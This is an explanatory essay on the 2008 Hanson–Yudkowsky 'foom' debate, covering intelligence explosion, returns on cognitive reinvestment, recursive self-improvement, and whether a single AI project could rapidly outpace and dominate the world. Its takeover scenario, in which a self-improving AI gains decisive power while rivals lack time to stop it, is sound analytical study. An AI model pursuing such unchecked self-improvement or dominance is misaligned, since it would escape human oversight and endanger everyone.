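# Returns on cognitive reinvestment: the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky foom debate and what followed

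## What were Hanson and Yudkowsky arguing about?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or "foom debate", was about how fast and how unevenly machine intelligence will grow once machines can help improve it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued mostly in blog posts in late 2008, debated again in person in 2011, and published the exchange as a book in 2013. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway rise in the ability of a single AI. Yudkowsky thought such a rise was likely enough to plan for. Hanson thought it was very unlikely, although he too expected machine intelligence to speed up the world economy enormously.

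### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea behind the dispute goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good (1962) had sketched the same idea more loosely. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

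Most of this follows from the definition, but the explosion doesn't, because "better" doesn't specify how much better. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one 1 percent better, which designs one 0.1 percent better, and so on. Every machine improves on its predecessor, as Good required, but none is ever much more than 11 percent better than the first. To get an explosion, Good needed a premise about how much each improvement in intelligence improves the next design. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), called one version of this premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

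### The debaters and the documents

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked on what he called "Friendly AI", roughly AI whose goals are good for people, at the nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

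Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about the subject on 23 June 2008, in a pair of posts that both men wrote in a hurry before catching planes. The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson posted a thought experiment called "Fund UberTool?", and continued into mid-December. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed three guest posts in total. The standard text is the e-book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which MIRI published in September 2013. In a review, Haggstrom (2013) noted that its editors mostly kept the posts in chronological order but departed from it in a few places to make the sequence more logical. The June posts, for instance, come after several from November, so the dates at the head of each chapter are a better guide to who answered whom.

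The live debate took place in June 2011 at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks because, in his experience, the contrarian usually gains votes in such debates. The number of votes also fell from 85 to 65, so the shift could be due as much to people who stopped voting as to people who changed their minds.

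The e-book includes a transcript of that evening, Kaj Sotala's 56-page summary of the whole dispute, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to turn his side of the argument into a research problem.

### Foom, and what Hanson expected instead

Yudkowsky defined foom, also called "hard takeoff", in a post of 1 December 2008, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes the definition as the summary of his position. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "Local" means that the increase happens to one AI or project while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly deliver technology that would take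 humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (machinery built to atomic precision).

Hanson's alternative was also fast by any ordinary standard. In his reading of history, the economy grows at a steady rate for a long time and then, rarely and with little warning, switches to a much faster steady rate. In 2008 he expected the next switch to take a few years at most and to leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. According to the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years.

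Hanson thought the most likely cause of a huge acceleration in growth was the whole-brain emulation, or "em", which is software copied from a scanned human brain that can do that person's work. Once computers can run ems, buying a computer amounts to hiring a skilled worker, and the workers can make more computers. Hanson had modelled such an economy in the 1990s and found that it would double within months. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody in the model needs to be smarter than a human. The growth comes from the number of workers, and the model doesn't cover minds smarter than any person or whether those minds could invent smarter ones. So although both men forecast a huge acceleration, only Yudkowsky forecast an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

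In a post of 18 November 2008, "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. He wrote that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

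Another economist, reviewing the e-book on the economics site Econlib in 2013, agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and from many places at once, but was surprised that Hanson, like Yudkowsky, considered it plausible at all.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The 2013 report calls the underlying quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI, a company or a civilisation can use the results of its mental work for something else, such as curing a disease, or it can put them back into the means of doing mental work, through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The returns are the further mental ability it gets by putting them back.

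Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, explained the difference with a $100 bond that pays 10 percent a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $10 every year, so the total received grows linearly, y = mt, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest receives $10, then $11, then $12.10. Growth is now proportional to the amount accumulated, dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate. With a starting amount of one, the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). The interest rate on the bonds stays the same however many the owner buys, but no one has a comparable guarantee for intelligence. The next improvement to a mind could be harder to find than the last one, or easier because the mind searching for it has improved.

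The 2013 report expresses this as the multiplication factor, k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. The term comes from reactor physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. Yudkowsky added that he was not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, only starting with a simple process before a complicated one.

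Suppose an AI first gains 10 units of ability, and each unit gained in one round produces k units in the next. At k = 0.5, the later rounds add 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total approaches 20. For any k below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − k). At k = 1, every round adds another 10, forever. At k = 1.1, the rounds add 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 and so on, and the total compounds without limit.

| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | In the long run |
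|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | stops at 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99.5 | stops at 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | grows by 10 a round |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | compounds |

Whether k is above or below one determines whether gains eventually grow or die out, but the difference is hard to see early on. With k = 0.9 the first three gains are 10, 9 and 8.1, and with k = 1.1 they are 10, 11 and 12.1. Anyone measuring real progress with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other. Gains can also add up to a large total when k is below one. With k = 0.99, a first gain of 10 units leads to a total of 1,000. These calculations hold k fixed for simplicity, but nobody in the debate believed it would be fixed in real AI systems.

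Yudkowsky described three scenarios that depend on the value of k. If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which smarter machines accomplish so little extra that they aren't worth building, and life goes on mostly as before. If k is slightly above one, the result is "intelligence combustion", in which AIs take over a growing part of the economy's mental work and the growth rate climbs gradually. If k is well above one and each gain is quickly available for reinvestment, the result is an "intelligence explosion", in which the first system to achieve sustained returns pulls far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, but noted in a footnote that Hanson hadn't confirmed this.

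### Size, speed and ownership

Yudkowsky conceded that placing the scenarios on a single line combines several things that could vary independently. For example, the case for combustion rests partly on the claim that no single AI will contribute more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science. That may well be true, but it is a claim about who does the work, and it is compatible with any value of k. It helps to separate three questions: how large the returns are, how long each round takes, and who keeps the gains.

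The number k measures the returns per round of reinvestment, not per day. At k = 1.1, the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds. If a round means designing a new chip and building the factory to make it, and takes a year, the gain doubles every seven years, which would be a remarkable economic boom but far slower than foom. If a round means that a program rewrites part of its own code and tests the result, and takes a day, the gain doubles every week. Short rounds can even make a process with shrinking gains look explosive. An AI with k = 0.9 and one-hour rounds would multiply its first gain almost tenfold in about two days and then stop. This is why the explosion scenario in the 2013 report specifies gains that the AI can reinvest on short timescales, without waiting for new chip factories.

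Yudkowsky did not insist that a foom would take only weeks or hours. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he accepted that one lasting two years would still support his argument. He reasoned that human timescales are a narrow range for a computer. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason for the process to be tuned to that range. In the comments, the discussion soon moved from speed to who would be left in control. Hanson replied that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". Another commenter added that the longer a foom takes, the likelier it is that a second one starts somewhere else.

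That was the question Hanson had opened with in November. His UberTool is an imaginary company that has found a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to keep improving in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Even if the tools greatly improved one another, the plan could still fail if rivals copied them or if the company depended on suppliers who shared in the profits.

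A few days later he listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the others. The lead narrows when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when firms depend on other firms. It widens when past wins make further wins easier or when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson thought that leads had, reassuringly, shrunk over the course of history. The form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, whereas farming and industry produced much less dominant winners. He believed this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

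After Hanson reworded a sentence about friendliness, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He said he focused mostly on recursivity. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it, and that he didn't see why AIs should accumulate advantages any more than teams of humans with tools do.

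Both men knew that ownership was a separate issue. In June Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving AI need not keep to one-month doubling times, nor cooperate with a society of equals, and called the cooperation point "a separate topic". Hanson complained in his reply that day that Yudkowsky's theory had so far implied nothing about how unequal the transition would be. In December Yudkowsky wrote that most critics of foom objected to "fast" while Hanson objected to "local". Yet their claims usually combined several issues. In 2011 Hanson concluded that one AI team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. A reader could agree because no innovation is that powerful, because a few weeks is too short, or because other teams would soon have the innovation too. Hanson's own em economy, with its monthly doublings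 shared among many owners, depends only on the last reason.

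## Why might one improvement in intelligence lead to many more?

Hanson had told Yudkowsky that he didn't see why AIs should accumulate advantages any more than teams of humans with tools do. Yudkowsky answered in several posts. In two of them, on 24 and 25 November 2008, he listed five "sources of discontinuity", or reasons minds might improve in sudden jumps. He called them cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and magic.

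### Cascades and insights

A cascade is a chain in which one advance makes a different advance possible. Yudkowsky's main example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the first of the two posts, was farming. Farmers stay in one place and trade repeatedly with the same people, which led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which could support specialists. Yudkowsky guessed that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject contributes more to it than a hundred farmers who think about it occasionally.

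A cascade can make progress look sudden even when the effort behind it is constant. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection didn't speed up when human ancestors split from chimpanzees, but each change in the human line happened to put another good one within reach, as if someone walking at a steady pace "fell up the stairs". He admitted that it is very hard to predict which advances will cascade, and even the history is disputed. One commenter pointed out that small numbers of unspecialised nomads seem to have contributed iron, riding and stirrups. Hanson replied that nomads who preyed on farmers were also specialists, because they specialised in war.

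An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. One development can lead to another, as farming led to writing, but calculus made a huge set of physics problems easier all at once. Yudkowsky illustrated a mind without insight by imagining creatures that evolve the ability to add 5, then separately the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover nearly everything the creatures meet, so general addition no longer gives them an advantage.

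Evolution occasionally produces something similar to an insight. When ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, first evolved, they could make far more kinds of protein than the cell was using, so many later adaptations were easier to evolve. Yudkowsky thinks human insights go further, because a person can often apply one to a new problem and get the answer with hardly any search. But nobody can repeat the steps Newton took to develop calculus and get a version that is twice as powerful, then one that is three times as powerful.

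### The Chicago reactor

A cycle, by contrast, repeats, using its output as its next input. Yudkowsky's economic example was someone who turns a potato and an hour of labour into a potato clock, sells the clock for two potatoes, and starts again. He used the first nuclear reactor to show that a process this regular need not behave smoothly.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court beneath Stagg Field. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor k rose as the pile grew, and Fermi calculated that it would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, suppressed the reaction until he was ready.

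On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, Fermi ordered his team to pull out the last rod in stages. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off, because k was still below one. Even at a k of 0.9994, one fission leads on average to only about 1,700 fissions before the chain dies out. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the reading would keep climbing. This raised k to 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. He let the pile run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold. Yudkowsky remarked that if Fermi had assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56, students in Chicago would have been in danger.

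The pile was controllable because some neutrons came late. At k = 1.0006 the intensity takes about 1,150 rounds of fission to double, so a doubling time of two minutes means an average round lasted about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons in a graphite pile cause their next fission within roughly a thousandth of a second, but about 0.65 percent come from the radioactive by-products of fission, typically seconds later. This small share makes the average round about a hundred times longer. Since k was only 0.06 percent above one, the reaction could not grow without the late neutrons, and their delay limited its speed. At a k of 1.01 it could have grown without them, and the intensity would have doubled about five times a second, too fast for anyone to push a rod back in.

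Yudkowsky mentioned that some neutrons in a fission chain reaction are delayed but didn't discuss how this slows the reaction's growth. A self-improving AI would have a similar limit on its speed only if some necessary step in each round of improvement was slow.

Yudkowsky called the analogy between an AI and a nuclear pile "inexact" and didn't expect an AI to grow at a smooth, calculable rate as the pile did. In a reactor the same reaction happens over and over, but no one can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He claimed that if improvements trigger further improvements regularly enough, it makes sense to ask what the AI's k is, meaning the average number of further improvements each one triggers.

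The first reader to comment didn't see what Hanson would dispute in this story. If anything, the reader thought, Hanson was the one in Fermi's position, since he was using established theory to predict that a foom was very unlikely, while Yudkowsky was more like a bystander warning Fermi that something unforeseen might upset his calculations. Another commenter thought this was too generous to Hanson, because Fermi had a precise mechanism and could check his numbers by experiment, whereas Hanson was extrapolating roughly from a few historical events. But this commenter agreed that the reactor only made a takeoff plausible, which Hanson had already granted to some degree, and that Yudkowsky had yet to show it was likely.

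That objection seems right. Fermi could say which layer would take k past one because physicists had measured how neutrons behave in uranium and graphite. Nobody in 2008 had measured how many further improvements one improvement to an AI leads to. Yudkowsky had also written in the post that economists treat new discoveries as coming from outside their models. Hanson pointed him to the literature on "endogenous growth", which models how an economy produces its own new ideas, and Yudkowsky added a correction. Hanson thought these growth models were at least as well tested as Yudkowsky's theories, but the second commenter thought none of the models gave numbers that anyone could apply to minds that learn faster than humans.

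### Changing the layer that does the discovering

Recursion, the fourth source of discontinuity, occurs when an AI works on redesigning its own thinking. Yudkowsky considered it the hardest part of the topic, because people have plenty of experience with cascades and cycles but almost none with redesigning their own brains.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection and human thought are both examples. Designing a bridge depends on several earlier processes of this kind, each building on the last. In the posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he sorted these processes into five layers and admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary.

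| Layer | In humans | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive (builds the mind) | Natural selection | Programmers at first, later the AI itself |
| Cognitive (does the thinking) | Neural circuitry | The AI's algorithms |
| Metaknowledge (how to find things out) | Science, mathematics | The AI's methods of research |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | What the AI knows |
| Object level (the actual task) | Building a bridge | Any task, including improving its own algorithms |

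Changes near the top have larger effects because everything below depends on them. But Yudkowsky argued that almost nothing produced at the bottom has ever changed the top. Evolution made cats, which are far more complicated than evolution, but cats didn't alter how evolution works. Sex was a rare exception because natural selection worked differently once organisms began to mix their genes. People have invented powerful methods such as science, but they did so with the same brain regions that the first farmers had. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, couldn't rewrite their own brain to follow it.

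Suppose someone asks a sufficiently capable AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task at the bottom of the table. But if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better mind, so work at the bottom layer has improved the top layer, which does the thinking. Yudkowsky found it plausible that a series of drugs, each raising people's IQ by five points, would shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years, because the drugs would change that top layer only slightly. With full recursion, by contrast, he expected progress either to stall or to explode.

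Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Many important innovations, he wrote, let people deliberately change things they previously had to take as given, and each one opens more ways for everything else to grow. Yudkowsky answered in a later post that inventing agriculture and using it to support more inventors is different from a program directly rewriting its own code. The two might have similar effects, he said, but that would need an argument. Hanson replied that one can describe almost any new thing either as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, so the question was which description is more useful.

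Yudkowsky used "magic", the last item on the list, to mean improvements that people today can't foresee. Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines but hardly about nanotechnology, and later generations surpassed their predictions with only human intelligence. An AI smarter than its makers might find quick ways to improve itself by more than they could imagine. This is a reason to be less confident in any upper limit on an AI's progress, but it isn't a mechanism like the other four sources and doesn't help estimate k.

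### Hanson's test of the theory

Yudkowsky had first set out the argument about layers in June 2008, and Hanson replied the same day with "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". Hanson took the theory to imply that the closer an innovation is to the top layer, the more it speeds up growth. If so, the arrival of natural selection and of human culture should have caused the largest accelerations in history, followed by cells, sex, writing and science, and everything else should have mattered much less.

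Hanson didn't find this pattern. One source he cited lists the main dramatic events in the fossil record as the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria at 3.5 billion, complex single cells at 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction at 1.1 billion and many-celled animals at 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of these five belonged to the second group and none to the first. More recently, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, although the theory implied that the arrival of humans should have had by far the strongest effect.

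Hanson also doubted that writing had caused the rise of farming or that scientific thinking had caused the rise of industry. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help anyone farm. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being particularly useful on its own. Hanson guessed that industry began when the economy became large and dense enough to support networks of specialists.

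Yudkowsky thought Hanson had read too much into the theory. In November he argued that population and production are poor measures of how well a process is finding new designs. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10 percent more energy and be 20 percent better at hunting. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves will replace the old ones, and there will be fewer wolves in total. He also argued that an innovation can have a huge effect without changing the upper layers. Between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, brains became much more sophisticated while natural selection worked much as it had before. He reasoned that if history accelerated this much without recursion, adding recursion should accelerate it far more.

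The theory Hanson tested was therefore stronger than the one Yudkowsky held. But the weaker version implies little about what the historical record should look like, so the record offers it little support. Hanson had asked in June why anyone should worry about a future change to the upper layers if past accelerations didn't come from such changes. In November he conceded that such innovations may well be larger than average, but said that many other factors also help predict an innovation's effect. He had also said in June that a system that can change its own design need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes", a point that applied directly to AI.

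### Programs that improved themselves and stopped

One of Yudkowsky's own examples of this is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Programmers can write the compiler in the language it translates and then run it on itself. The new compiler is faster, but it applies the same optimisations as the old one, so running it on itself again produces the same result. In his December post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compared this to buying a single bond and never reinvesting the interest.

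He did notice an exception for a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every possible speed-up, because a faster version will find more of them. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 percent faster and the extra gains stay in proportion. The second pass brings the total to 24 percent, the third to 24.8 percent, and the total never exceeds 25 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

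EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around the early 1980s, came closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could invent and change other heuristics, including themselves. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". According to Lenat, most of the conceptual work went into finding a way to write rules that could usefully modify themselves without always breaking. EURISKO helped design computer chips and became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before.

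EURISKO's improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped it prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought that it was in one sense more recursive than humans or natural selection, since it could change the rules that changed its rules, but that it lacked insight. It made its changes blindly or by simple procedures, so it searched the possibilities slowly. On this account, an AI can take off only if it is good at the kind of work that would improve it, as well as recursive.

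Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation for the slowdown, which had led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to enter a huge store of everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, but Hanson found Lenat's explanation quite plausible. If EURISKO needed better ways of thinking, a few discoveries might be enough to restart the process, but if it needed millions of facts, progress would depend on slowly accumulating them. We can't tell from one program which explanation was right.

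### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson's examples were about people with tools. Tools often improve one another in a loop, where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the loop is short and the help is strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly for a while. But Hanson wrote that such bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. He gave this as the reason an investor should doubt UberTool, a company he had imagined.

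The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at thinking, including about how to build better tools. He led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought it had about as good a start as any UberTool could hope for, because it had understood the most powerful invention of the century before almost anyone else and was using it to improve its own tools. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because tools also need thousands of small improvements that a large community of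 builders and users gradually works out. He asked why the same story should be reasonable for a small team of AIs if the UberTool plan was unreasonable.

Yudkowsky replied on 26 November with "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which argued that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of mental work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but most of the labour of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the brain does by processes that nobody can see or adjust. If Engelbart thought that struggling with the typewriter took ten times as much of a writer's mental effort as it really did, an expected gain of 20 percent would turn out to be 2 percent. His software also could not turn its users into more Engelbarts. Yudkowsky had written the day before that things would have been different if every click of the mouse had raised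 Engelbart's IQ by one point.

The laboratory also depended on the outside world for most of its progress. If a team makes only 1 percent of the advances it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent. The other 99 percent comes from chip makers, programmers and scientists elsewhere, who don't benefit from the team's private tools. Yudkowsky compared this to a reactor in which only 1 percent of the uranium could take part in the chain reaction.

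Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made office workers only 10 percent more productive than they were in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he was interested only in the part of the gain that goes into making still better tools. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if no one had invented the mouse, since some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, an old text editor.

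An AI that did the thinking itself could escape both limits. It could improve the hidden part of thinking that Engelbart's software left alone, and it could take over more and more of the work that other people do for an UberTool. This is a reasonable explanation of how an AI differs from a mouse, but it applies only to an AI that already does most of the research and engineering its progress depends on. An AI that merely helped human researchers would be in much the same position as Engelbart's tools. Hanson also asked why other AIs wouldn't soon adopt whatever one AI discovered, just as everyone had adopted Engelbart's inventions. Yudkowsky agreed that the mouse had taken over the world, but in a "broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth.

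## Must a self-improving system either stall or explode?

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would either stop improving almost at once or take off, with very little chance of anything in between. He argued this in three posts from December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, *Hard Takeoff* and *Sustained Strong Recursion*. If he was right, people can dismiss a gentle, human-paced takeoff without knowing exactly how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are.

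### The keyhole

The argument starts from two historical cases in which the improver stayed largely the same while its products got better. Natural selection worked in much the same way for hundreds of millions of years and improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains have barely changed in the last ten thousand years, and in that time they have produced technology at a roughly exponential rate or somewhat faster.

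An AI that rewrites its own algorithms is both the improver and the thing being improved. Yudkowsky described this as a change from y = f(t), where progress y depends on time t, to dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. Reinvesting the interest on a bond makes the same change. Technology already grew exponentially when the brains behind it stayed constant, so Yudkowsky reasoned that it should grow much faster than exponentially once it improves those brains too. In *Hard Takeoff* he applied this to Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every 18 months. He thought "it would be really odd" if the law stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research.

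A system that feeds its progress back into itself can also make almost no further progress, as happened with the self-optimising compiler and EURISKO, which soon used up the few improvements they could find. Growth would stay steady at a human pace only if improvements became harder to find at just the rate the AI became better at finding them. Yudkowsky called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought it extremely narrow.

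He admitted two loopholes. The returns might change completely just beyond the range people have observed, or deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution hadn't. He found both contrived, and asked why, if designers take the easy gains first, those gains would run out at about the human level and not far above it.

In a postscript, he expressed doubt about one of his premises. He wrote that economic output clearly grows exponentially, but he doubted that knowledge does, because it seems odd to say that humanity has learned as much since 1938 as in all of history before. This weakens the argument somewhat, since an AI redesigning itself would be feeding back mostly knowledge.

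### Researchers who run on their own chips

Some readers told Yudkowsky that chip engineers already use computers, so Moore's law is already recursive. He answered by imagining that Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only computers from 1998, or had sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that this would hardly matter, with chips doubling in power every 19 or 17 months instead of every 18.

A former Intel employee replied in the comments that this was wrong. Chip development speeds up roughly in proportion to the available computing power, he wrote, and a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead. But making transistors smaller also takes a lot of physical experimentation, and much of that wouldn't go any faster. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he hadn't known how heavily Intel depended on physics simulations.

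In the post's main example, the engineers and everyone else in the economy are software running on the chips the engineers make. Each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of the engineers' experienced time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes nine months by an outside clock, the one after that 4.5 months, and so on. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, by which time the engineers have made infinitely many doublings.

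This sum assumes that they wait for each doubling to finish before moving to faster chips. If they upgrade continuously, the first doubling takes only 13 months, because they speed up while working on it. If y is the time they experience, in months, then dy/dt = 2^(y/18), and y becomes infinite after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. Yudkowsky used the simpler form dy/dt = e^y, whose solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is the time at which y becomes infinite.

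No real computer could do this, as Yudkowsky said, but the example shows that an obstacle can hold the engineers up for long only if the work needed to overcome it doesn't speed up along with the chips. Suppose that chips stop improving until someone makes a breakthrough that takes ten years of research. If the engineers already run 64 times faster than biological humans, the outside world waits less than two months. The physical experiments at Intel were an obstacle that wouldn't speed up with the chips. Yudkowsky avoided it by assuming that robots would speed up as fast as the chips, and he noted that if sensors and manipulators are the real limit, their rate of progress belongs in the equation instead.

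Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. He also pointed out that several factors can encourage one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that most AIs wouldn't take off, and that a process whose output is flat or bounded could stay stuck for a billion years. He also didn't consider the example realistic, because its researchers become faster but no smarter.

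Chip design seems to have been a loop of the kind Hanson described. *The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 blog post, points out that engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, but that designing each new generation in the same time takes twice as much computing power as the last. The former Intel employee had also noticed that design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. The difficulty rose about as fast as engineers' ability to handle it, which is the balance Yudkowsky thought so unlikely.

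The balance at Intel may not have been a coincidence. Engineers can take on as much complexity as their tools will handle within a normal product cycle, and Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might spend just enough to reach a certain percentage improvement each time. But people living at ordinary speed decide how long a product cycle lasts. If they ran on the chips, the cycle would shorten as the chips got faster, so the balance doesn't refute his example.

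### How wide is the middle?

A simple equation makes it possible to test the claim that there is almost nothing between a stall and an explosion. Let I be the AI's ability, and suppose that

dI/dt = c·I^a

where c sets the initial speed and a determines how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Yudkowsky's substitution gives the same equation, with c = 1, when the original process follows y = t^a. Each doubling of I takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

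| a | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years | keeps growing, by a falling percentage |
| 0.9 | 1.9 years | 14 years | keeps growing, by a falling percentage |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | grows exponentially |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years | infinite after 15 years |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years | infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 17 hours | 2 years | infinite after 2 years |

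Growth stays at the same percentage forever only if a is exactly 1, so in that sense the middle ground between stalling and exploding is a single value. But ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take 14 years at a = 0.9 and 7.5 years at a = 1.1, and people could follow growth at either pace. Thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, take 98 years and 13 years, and the gap keeps widening. The middle ground is therefore narrow only if the same rule holds over an enormous range of ability.

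The equation also never produces a stall. When a is between 0 and 1, the AI improves by more each year in absolute terms, though by a smaller percentage. It stops only if it runs out of improvements, as the compiler did. Yudkowsky told Hanson that if returns are less than linear, the recursive version of a process is slower than the original. But his own substitution turns y = √t into dy/dt = √y, which grows as t²/4 and so is faster than the original in the long run. Growth therefore neither stalls nor explodes for any value of a between 0 and 1, which is too wide a range to call a keyhole.

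The value of a also does not determine by itself whether growth is fast. At a = 1, an AI that doubles its ability every day becomes a thousand times more capable in ten days, which is clearly a foom. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, gives the opposite example of a savings account that pays 1 percent, which also grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Even at a = 2, an AI whose first doubling takes 20 years needs 40 years to explode. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* complained that Yudkowsky's equation cannot distinguish fast growth from slow unless someone estimates the growth rate, and the complaint seems fair.

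Any such estimate also depends on how one measures ability. *The Curve of Capability* reports that each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of points to a computer's chess rating. Progress that is exponential when measured by computing power is therefore roughly linear when measured by chess rating.

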